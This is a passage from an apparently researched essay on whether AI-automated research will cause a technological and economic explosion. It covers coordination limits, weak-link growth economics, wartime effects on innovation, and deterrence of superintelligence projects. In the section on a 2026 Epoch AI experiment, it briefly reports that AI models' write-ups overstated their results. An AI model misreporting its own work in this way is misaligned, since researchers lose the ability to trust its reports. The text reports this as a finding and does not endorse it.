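AI companies could not run every possible experiment at once. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, storing all the possible versions would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and their choices depend on earlier results. Within each experiment, some calculations also have to wait for others. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced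 quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

AIs doing research should still be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results instantly. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI research to cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. After that, progress might depend on slower improvements in coordination. None of the three cases is a stall, and Trammell thinks a technological explosion is probable. But a surge followed by years of slower growth would be natural if coordination fell behind.

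Nobody has properly measured how many AI agents can work on a research problem before they begin to repeat each other's work. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time. The experiment would be fairly cheap, and its result would replace one of the biggest guesses in the subject.

### What AI researchers can do so far

All these models describe what happens once AI can do the research, but two experiments in 2026 suggest that AI could not yet do the hardest part.

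Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether recent models could invent a training method as good as one that humans had just published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. The models' write-ups also overstated the results.

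For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. Those papers' authors then graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

Three research problems are a very small sample, and newer models have since surpassed those used in both tests. The tests provide evidence about when AI will replace human researchers, but little about how fast progress would be afterward. They also suggest where a slowdown might begin. If AI makes engineering almost instant but good ideas remain scarce, research will speed up until finding ideas takes most of the time, and further improvements in engineering will then help little.

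The companies' own accounts are more favourable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one OpenAI model carrying out the later stages of another's training from a rather vague instruction. It also reports that Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make under 10% of decisions about direction. These accounts are compatible with the two experiments, because the few decisions that people still make may be the ones that matter most.

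### Low apples and high ones

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this mixture of success and failure. Possible improvements to an algorithm are like apples on a tree. A robot picks faster and more cheaply than a person, but can reach only the lower branches. It soon strips them, and then a second robot of the same height adds nothing. As of March 2026, they thought that AI agents got stuck on a well-studied problem after making about as much progress as a professional could in a week to a month.

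The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work on a small language model for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but they were mostly adjustments to existing settings. In a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, a new method that humans invented cut the time by 21 per cent, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each.

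Most models of recursive self-improvement imply that better AI permanently speeds up research. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI instead brings a burst of improvements, followed by a pause until a more capable generation arrives. Cunningham and Shetty compare this to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change in short bursts between long periods of stability. They still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release AI models so often and because human discoveries make further improvements possible for AI.

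The robots may also grow taller from the apples they pick. Suppose every 10 apples let the next generation reach 8 more. The first 10 lead to 8, then 6.4, and so on, and the harvest levels off at 50. If every 10 apples led to 12 more, the harvest would keep growing as long as the branches above were equally full. A bare stretch halfway up the tree could therefore stop the robots, even with plenty of fruit above it, until people found a way past.

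This is a good reason to expect pauses, but the model doesn't predict how long they will last. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that AI had helped solve about fifty of the problems left by Paul Erdős and that some six hundred remained. Tao thought the next big advance in AI models might make a few more solvable.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a related pattern that they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI gets better and better at improving only one of them. Progress speeds up for a while. But once that process costs almost nothing, training still costs half as much as it did at the start, and improving the same process further barely lowers the total. Growth stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too. Researchers who looked only at the early data would find that the condition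 for self-sustaining acceleration was met.

In two more speculative models, AI or research itself undermines growth. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), new knowledge comes from combining existing ideas. AI makes combining them easier, but it also leads researchers to combine ideas that are closer together. In a simulation, knowledge grows faster as AI takes over more tasks, then more slowly past a certain level of automation.

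*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) models repeated booms and slumps in innovation. When the stock of knowledge is high, new ideas can become so difficult to find that innovation collapses. Knowledge then declines, which makes innovation easier again, and the recovery overshoots. Progress could therefore come in fits and starts even without a war or disaster. But the cycle continues only if knowledge is lost. Such loss is more plausible for practical skills, which disappear when nobody uses them, than for results that machines have stored and can copy perfectly.

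### What a doubled pace can tell us

Evidence from late 2026 favours acceleration. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025 and, as Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause.

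Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR is right, AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario the same group published in 2025, which many readers considered extreme. Until this autumn, even the group member who expected the fastest progress put the chance of superhuman AI researchers before 2029 at only 50%.

This should make us doubt that diminishing returns will stop AI before it overtakes human researchers, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens next. The group forecasts when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, which is roughly when L begins to rise with A in the research equation. Even if the forecast is exactly right, β could still be greater than λ. Progress would then be very fast at first, but each later doubling would take longer than the one before.

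Some of the present speed-up may also come from companies shifting much of their computing to AI researchers, which they can do only once. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share could grow 100-fold again only if it were still 1 per cent or less. Once AI researchers are using most of the chips a company can spare, the company will need better software or more chips to add more AI researchers.

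## How far would the slowest parts of the economy hold back the rest?

The philosopher Max More, who in 1998 predicted a "surge" instead of a singularity, was sure that someone would eventually build AI as capable as humans, but he doubted that the rest of the world would change as fast as the AI did. A mind much faster than ours would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything physical, it would need money, equipment and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would usually have to work at their pace. He thought a few such minds would make little difference, and although millions of them would bring impressively fast improvements, he expected even those to spread through the economy gradually.

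His evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He allowed that physical change could be fast if robotics and nanotechnology were already advanced when superintelligence arrived. But he had no way to calculate how much the slow parts of an economy hold back the fast ones. Economists now have one, and the answer depends mostly on one number.

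### Why free software would add only 2 per cent

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. The crew would have died even if everything else on board had worked perfectly. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of economic development after the seals. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that, under this theory, the hardest part to replace limits the speed of any complicated process. Economists call such a part a weak link, meaning an essential task whose slow improvement limits the whole.

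How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If an input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the others, producers use about σ per cent more of it relative to them. When σ is 0, they need inputs in fixed proportions, as with left and right shoes. When σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one input makes output unlimited. When σ is below 1, every input is essential, so an unlimited supply of one can raise output only up to a limit.

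Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. Suppose that σ is 0.5, and that we measure the amount of software, S, and the amount of everything else, R, so that both start at 1. Output, Y, then follows

1/Y = 0.02/S + 0.98/R

Doubling the amount of software raises output by 1 per cent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 1.8 per cent. Making software free and unlimited raises output by 2 per cent, so the first doubling provides half of the possible gain.

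Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. (Charles Jones also proposed the research equation that economists use to describe diminishing returns.) If tasks that account for a share s of all spending become free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives this factor for several values of s and σ.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
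|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 | infinite |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | infinite |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | infinite |
| 95 per cent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | infinite |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They estimate that work people could do remotely at a computer makes up about a third of the economy. With that σ, output would rise by just under a fifth if AI did all of this work for free.

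This calculation assumes that the rest of the economy stays as it was. If the workers and machines that AI replaced moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, those tasks would produce 50 per cent more, and the total gain would be nearly 80 per cent, though it would still happen only once.

The case for slow growth therefore needs σ to be well below 1. Economists who measure how easily machines replace workers usually get figures below 1, and one review puts the average at 0.3. Nordhaus (2017) judged the figure to be close to 1 in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* The disagreement may be small, because these studies also count machines taking over tasks that people used to do, which makes substitution between tasks look easier than it is.

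Better evidence comes from computers. If σ were above 1, the collapse in the price of computing should have led businesses to spend a growing share of their money on it. The share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3 per cent. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but that its user is not 100 million times more productive.

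### An explosion in slow motion

The same theory also explains how economies grow. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and four fifths in 2023. If businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth. Better machines soon stop helping if they only do the same jobs. Most of the growth came from gradually moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

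Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation helps researchers find new ideas, and new ideas make further automation possible. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent above the old trend. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, provided machines can eventually do everything. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth could explode, but slowly.

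These figures are not precise. In a January draft by Jones and Tonetti, the slow simulation gained 19 per cent by 2060. In slides from May, Jones puts that gain at 15 per cent, and growth in the fast simulation at 13 per cent by 2040. The historical data are uncertain too, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when. They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation happened at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

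The fast simulation also starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect an outcome in between, but the economy is currently much closer to the slow case.

### How soon could machines do the last tasks?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that there is nothing particularly "AI" about this model. In it, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportions, whereas in reality a bottleneck attracts inventors because removing it is profitable. Jones himself says that weak links earn high returns. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up AI research in particular. Companies can already buy something close to a digital software engineer, and if they could buy other digital workers too, slow growth in the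 number of humans would matter much less. Coey also doubts that rates estimated from the past 40 years will still apply once AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work.

He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. Aiming research at a bottleneck works well if the bottleneck is a lack of ideas, but less well if it is an experiment that takes five years. A digital worker can remove a bottleneck in accounting, but not in nursing.

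The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disagrees about the timing. He expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker by about 2030, and the economy to be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. He argues that once robots can do every job that growth requires, it no longer matters how badly a shortage of human labour would hold production back. He adds that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can transfer what it learns from one task to another.

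Bayesian Investor is right about the data. His evidence about robots is weaker, because it relies partly on METR's time horizons, which mostly cover software work, and on his claim that the same trend applies to physical tasks. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge. Bayesian Investor replies, in effect, that robot software now mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering.

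Even if he is right about 2030, factories would still need time to build the robots. If they made a million that year and doubled production every year, the total would pass a billion in 2039. Growth of 30 per cent by 2040 is therefore possible, but production would have to keep doubling for a decade without serious interruption.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching economic singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20 per cent a year. In his theory, a singularity happens if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between information technology and everything else is above 1. Producers then rely more and more on the input that improves fastest, so growth speeds up. In one simulation, σ is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and machines improve by 10 per cent a year. Growth remains modest for decades, then rises beyond the top of his chart after about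 70 years.

Nordhaus tested US data for six signs expected of an economy on this path. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of his tests up to date and has dropped the others.

| Symptom | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace workers easily (σ above 1) | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | No break from recent levels |
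| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Yes, but 20 per cent growth is about a century away | Still rising |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No | Dropped, could go either way |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but more than a century away | Rising |
| Official figures miss a surge in productivity | No | Dropped for now, hard to measure |

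Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but he got his dates by extending straight lines, while his own simulation produces a curve that bends sharply upwards. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would reach 80 per cent around 2100. If AI began to replace workers quickly, it would reach that level much sooner. His tests are good at detecting an explosion that has already begun, but they give little warning beforehand.

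In July 2026, Stanford's tracker rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of business assets that consists of software and research. Both continue upward trends that began long before modern AI. The tracker can still count them as strong evidence because it compares each indicator with its level in 2010.

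Economists also disagree about what recent productivity figures mean. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, sees signs of gains from AI in American data that statisticians revised sharply upwards in early 2026. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, calculates that slower growth in labour inputs could account for the whole improvement, without any contribution from technology. Either way, AI's effect on national productivity is tiny compared with the change inside AI companies.

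### Fast proofs and slow trials

Mathematics has few weak links, because finding a proof takes no factory or laboratory and a computer can check the result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) recounts how OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems, in October 2026. In November, an AI system proved a famous conjecture about quantum computers on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month.

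Medicine has many slow steps. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) announced the start of a final-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug Insilico discovered with AI to treat lung scarring. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well. Faster thinking does little to shorten the wait to see whether patients' lungs get worse, though regulators could accept less evidence.

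A long trial delays each drug but need not reduce the number that reach patients each year. If AI found ten times as many good drugs and hospitals could test them all at once, ten times as many would reach patients each year after the initial wait. A shortage of laboratories, doctors or volunteers is worse, because the extra drugs would then only lengthen the queue for testing.

Something like this seems to be happening in science. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. These are scientists' own impressions, and a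 longer backlog isn't a problem if it lets them test better ideas. But the results suggest that experiments are not speeding up as much as thinking.

The same thing happens even in software, where nothing physical slows the work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same programmers and σ were 0.5, coding would account for about 36 per cent of the cost of a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent, unless programmers used the time saved to speed up the rest of the work.

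Jobs contain weak links too. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. When AI takes over most of a job, the part that remains can become more valuable, and it becomes worthless only when AI can do the whole job.

### A delay or a lasting stall?

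Weak links cause a delay if machines eventually take over every essential task, and a lasting stall if they never do. Jones and Tonetti consider both cases. Suppose that 5 per cent of tasks always need a human and that machines become infinitely good at the rest. With a σ of 0.3, output ends up 3.6 times as high as it would otherwise have been. After that, it can grow only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. Income would then take about 140 years to double.

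If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In an intermediate case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth in the slow simulation of this case rises very gradually towards 19 per cent a year. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so economists with accurate data for that whole period still could not tell whether growth would explode or stall.

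Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still be doing for decades, including rewiring an old building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Better robots could acquire the dexterity and judgment that rewiring needs. But people may go on wanting human athletes and carers even if robots are better at both, so that work could stay with humans indefinitely.

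Nordhaus imagines an economy that produces only information, which gets cheaper very fast, and handicrafts, which barely get cheaper. If people are reluctant to replace one with the other, they end up spending nearly all their money on handicrafts, and total consumption grows only as fast as craftsmen become more productive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. So far it has reduced growth in American consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

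But an economy like this could still be making rapid scientific progress, because research does not depend on human footballers. Bayesian Investor similarly says that growth does not require the tasks most likely to resist automation. Human preferences could therefore hold down output for centuries without stopping technology. A weak link could stall technology too only if research itself depended on it, as it might on slow experiments or scarce equipment.

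### Robots that build robots

Robots that could do all physical work, including making more robots, would remove the largest weak link. Today a company that buys more machines soon runs out of people to operate and repair them. If machines could do everything without people, the only limit on building more would be how much of their output was used to build more.

Jones and Tonetti assume that machines and buildings are worth two and a half years of output, that people invest a fifth of output in new ones, and that 5 per cent wear out each year. On these figures, the stock grows by 3 per cent a year. If each machine became twice as productive, investing the same share of output would add twice as much to the stock, which would then grow by 11 per cent a year. A second doubling would raise this to 27 per cent, and a third to 59 per cent, with people still investing a fifth of output.

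Growth might run away even if machines can't do everything at the start. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data make machines more productive, and the economy gathers more data as it grows. Neither data nor additional machines could produce runaway growth alone, but each makes the other more useful, and together they make output infinite within a finite time. This happens even though tasks are hard to substitute for one another, because machines eventually become good enough to replace people within each task.

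The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has an indicator of how close industry is to building itself. It traces the money spent on a product back through the whole supply chain and measures the share that goes to the owners of machines and other capital instead of to workers. At 100 per cent, machines would be reproducing themselves without human labour. In electronics, one of the most likely places for this to start, the share is flat or falling slightly. As of July 2026, the economic data showed no sign of self-building industry.

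If rapid growth does begin, other things will become scarce. Conversable Economist notes that AI cannot create land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the main limits after 2030. These limits would slow an economy that was already growing far faster than any in history. More's argument is therefore strongest for the period after superhuman AI arrives but before there are enough robots to act on its ideas. That period could last a few years or several decades, and progress would seem to surge in some fields and plateau in others.

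Jones also warns that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may bring the harm sooner. An attacker has to break only one link in the chain, whereas nearly every link must improve before the economy gets the full benefit of a new technology. His example is someone using a superhuman AI programmer to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

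## Does conflict slow technology or speed it up?

An attacker can do a lot of damage by breaking only one link, but war has also led governments to fund radar, mass-produced penicillin and the first nuclear reactors. Conflict kills people and destroys equipment, cuts off trade and the exchange of knowledge, and leads governments to keep discoveries secret. It also leads them to pay for research that nobody would otherwise have funded. Whether conflict slows technology or speeds it up depends on the size of these four effects, and economists have found ways to study each.

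### What military money buys

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development spent about half a billion dollars on more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, call this one of the largest public investments in applied research in American history. They collected data on every invention the office funded, and compared places and technologies that received a lot of its money with those that received little. A county that had won many electronics contracts, for example, usually produced more electronics patents after the war than other counties did, and the lead lasted until at least the 1970s. These places also gained high-tech companies and jobs, and kept attracting more of both.

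The office tended to choose places that already had good laboratories, so some of them might have pulled ahead anyway. Comparing places also doesn't measure how much the whole country gained, because some of the gain in one place may have come from engineers leaving another, for example if they moved from Ohio to Massachusetts.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied industries across many rich countries, as well as individual French firms. They found that when government research funding rises by 10 per cent, companies increase their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent. They also found that productivity rises and that companies in the same industry abroad do more research. Governments may favour industries that were about to grow anyway, which would make the funding look more effective than it is. To avoid this problem, they used only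 the part of each industry's funding that they could predict from changes in defence research. Military budgets rise mainly because of foreign threats, and have little to do with the prospects of, say, the chemical industry.

This is good evidence that military research can speed up technology, but most of it comes from countries that were not being bombed. A government could fund research into energy or cancer in the same way. War, or the threat of it, mainly adds the political will to pay.

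### What mobilisation costs

Most of a war's effects on an economy lie outside research. The economist Alexander Field studied American factories' total factor productivity, which is how much they produce from a given amount of labour and capital. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) estimates that this productivity was rising by 3.05 per cent a year before the war, then fell. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) gives the rate for the war years. The figures below for 1945 to 1948 are derived from the others.

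| Period | Change per year | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–1941 | +3.05 per cent | +44 per cent |
| 1941–1945 | −5.1 per cent | −18 per cent |
| 1945–1948 | +3.5 per cent | +11 per cent |
| 1941–1948 | −1.4 per cent | −9 per cent |

Factories had about 60 per cent more capital in 1948 than in 1941, but an hour of work produced hardly more. If productivity had kept growing at its 1930s pace, it would have been 24 per cent above its 1941 level in 1948, instead of 9 per cent below. Making up the difference would take ten years of growth at the 1930s pace.

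Workers learned quickly during the Second World War, which leads many people to believe, mistakenly, that the war sped up productivity growth. Field explains the mistake with a simplified example. A factory gets better at building B-24 bombers, so each one costs less. It then has to replace its specialised tools to build the larger B-29, and costs jump before falling again. Productivity seems to rise while the factory builds each model, even if the factory is no more efficient at the end than it was at the start. After the war, the United States stopped making most of these weapons, so much of what workers had learned was no longer useful.

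The economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical of Field's account, and wartime productivity is hard to measure. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, and nobody knows how much of the difference was quality and how much was inflation. Field therefore relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948, since the United States had spent barely 5 per cent of its wartime defence total by December 1941. Other episodes fit his account. American factory workers produced less per hour in 1919 than in 1914, and the military build-ups for Korea and Vietnam and under Ronald Reagan lowered manufacturing productivity for the first few years.

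Field's findings are compatible with those of Gross and Sampat. A research agency can help create an electronics industry in one place while car factories elsewhere spend years learning to make tanks and then switching back to cars. The war brought some technologies forward and held back the general improvement of manufacturing, so its effect on the direction of progress is clearer than its effect on the speed.

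### Isolation, secrecy and lost people

By April 1942, Japan had cut off almost all of America's supply of natural rubber. Many people had foreseen the danger. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* describes how the shortage further reduced productivity and weakened the armed forces. The government responded by building a synthetic rubber industry, which supplied most of the country's rubber by the end of the war.

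Knowledge from abroad is harder to replace. In the First World War, scientists on opposing sides stopped receiving each other's journals and attending the same conferences, and the Allies boycotted German scientists well into the 1920s. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that researchers who had relied on leading work from the other side afterward published less in top journals and produced less Nobel-nominated research.

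Secrecy can have a similar effect within one country. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Daniel Gross, in a separate study from his work with Sampat, found that the orders made the secret inventions harder to bring to market and reduced later inventions that built on them. The office lifted most of the orders soon after the war, which means much of the damage was delay.

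Losing people may do more lasting harm than losing buildings. Waldinger studied German university departments, comparing those where the Nazis had dismissed Jewish scientists to those that Allied bombers had hit. The dismissals reduced scientific output far more than the bombing did, and their effect lasted for decades, while the bombed departments recovered. But many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain and the United States, so science as a whole lost much less than Germany did.

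### Can people forget how to do things?

Losing a technique altogether would be the clearest setback. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas separated it from mainland Australia. Its people stopped fishing, making bone tools and probably sewing fitted winter clothes. He proposed isolation, rather than war, as the cause.

Suppose that everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, but a few get lucky and do better, and a larger group has more lucky learners. In Henrich's model, average skill changes in each generation by

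Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. If α is 8 times β, a group needs about 1,700 learners to preserve the skill. If α is 9 times β, it needs about 4,600. Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants when Europeans arrived, so on these illustrative figures they would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

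The anthropologist Dwight Read and other critics think the Tasmanians may have stopped needing these techniques. Seals and shellfish were better food than fish, and people needed less sewn clothing as the climate grew milder after the ice age. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size is a poor guide to how complex a society's tools are. Laboratory experiments partly support Henrich, because larger groups are better at preserving knowledge of how to do complicated tasks, but the archaeological evidence fits both explanations.

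After the Roman state in Britain collapsed in the early fifth century, potters there stopped using the wheel, and nobody reintroduced it for almost 300 years, according to the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins. Builders also stopped working in brick and mortared stone. Historians disagree about how widespread the collapse was and how much of it war caused. In 2025, Christopher Loveluck and colleagues reported that metalworking pollution in sediment from Aldborough in Yorkshire continued long after the Romans left and fell sharply only in the mid-sixth century. Potters may also have lost their customers before their skill, since the army and the towns had bought most of their pots.

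In 1998, Sandberg claimed that real losses of technology have been rare. Both cases fit this claim, because people elsewhere still made bone tools and used potter's wheels. The record may be biased, though, since a technique that disappeared everywhere might have left no trace.

Writing things down helps less than one might expect. In the 2000s, the American nuclear weapons programme found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a classified material it had produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and almost everyone with the expertise had left. Engineers eventually worked out how to make it again, but this took years and tens of millions of dollars. A devastated country might have to do the same for thousands of materials at once, without the advantages of wealth and peace.

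### Vinge's three futures

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge described three futures that might follow if software never became good enough to produce a singularity. He drew them on a graph of human population against the most powerful single source of energy people could control. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, the curve starts with fewer than 100,000 people and 0.3 kilowatts, reaches one-megawatt steam engines at a population of one billion, and continues to 13-gigawatt power stations. The Black Death is barely visible on the curve.

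In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side deters the other because it could retaliate even after a devastating attack. Deterrence fails on one "bad afternoon", and the survivors fall back to the Stone Age and slowly die out. Vinge was sceptical of some claims about nuclear winter, but he thought military planners kept raising the level of damage they considered acceptable.

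In "The Golden Age", progress stalls without a disaster. The population falls peacefully to about 3 billion, education and communication make people wiser, and they have thousands of years to absorb what they already know. Power and population still rise a little in the very long run.

"The Wheel of Time" is a cycle of disaster and recovery that Vinge thought more likely than a golden age. In this scenario, the most useful people are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who recover lost tools and techniques. Vinge recommended building self-sufficient settlements in space so that no single disaster could reach everyone and separate societies could learn from one another's mistakes.

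Whether such cycles prevent long-run progress depends on how much people gain between disasters. If capability grows by 2 per cent a year and disaster strikes once a century, capability rises about sevenfold between disasters, and a disaster would have to destroy 86 per cent of it to cancel the gain. If capability grows by only 0.1 per cent a year, losing a tenth is enough. A civilisation that progresses quickly can therefore recover from disasters that would keep a slower one permanently stuck, provided that weapons do not become more destructive at the same pace.

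### Does rapid progress make war more likely?

In the late 1990s, the physicist Mark Gubrud argued that if advanced AI fully automated weapons production, two roughly equal powers would each feel pressure to attack before the other got ahead. Whichever struck first would have an advantage where their forces were close together, at sea or in space.

Suppose automated factories double a country's arsenal every month. A rival that starts three months later has one-eighth as many weapons. If arsenals grew by 3 per cent a year, the same delay would leave it less than 1 per cent behind. Faster production therefore turns a small lead into a decisive one and leaves less time to negotiate.

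Hanson modeled an economy in which machine intelligence raises growth tenfold or more. In 1998, Yudkowsky responded by quoting Gubrud and saying that such a world would probably end in the violent death of a significant fraction of humanity. Hanson replied that Gubrud's argument applied to any new technology, and that wars had not clearly become worse even though technology was changing much faster than a thousand years earlier. He added that even if Gubrud was right, this would not contradict his own predictions, which were about growth, wages and population.

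Hanson was right that rapid growth and war can both happen. But a fifty-year growth forecast is of little use if it leaves out a war that is likely in the tenth year. His historical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Gubrud was concerned with how quickly one rival could overtake another. Technology can advance rapidly for centuries without upsetting the military balance if all the great powers advance together.

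### Deterring superintelligence with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former CEO of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) start from a similar fear. They expect that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres or their power supply.

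The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They think a crude form of it is the default, because the largest AI projects need data centres that are hard to hide or protect. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing which projects are threatening, building data centres far from cities, setting out the steps of escalation in advance and allowing inspections. If it worked, the stalemate would postpone superintelligence while ordinary uses of AI continued.

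The comparison with nuclear deterrence has drawn the most criticism. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition for a nuclear first strike to be worthwhile. The prize for disarming the enemy has to be worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the cost of retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success needs a prize of about 12. With a 10 per cent chance, the prize has to be 910, so missiles that can survive an attack are a strong deterrent. But a state that had built obedient AI as capable as people in every field might leave its rival no way to retaliate. If it lost control of the AI, the rival would suffer too, even if the rival had waited patiently. Sabotage has to deter a state before it succeeds, because revenge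 may be impossible afterwards.

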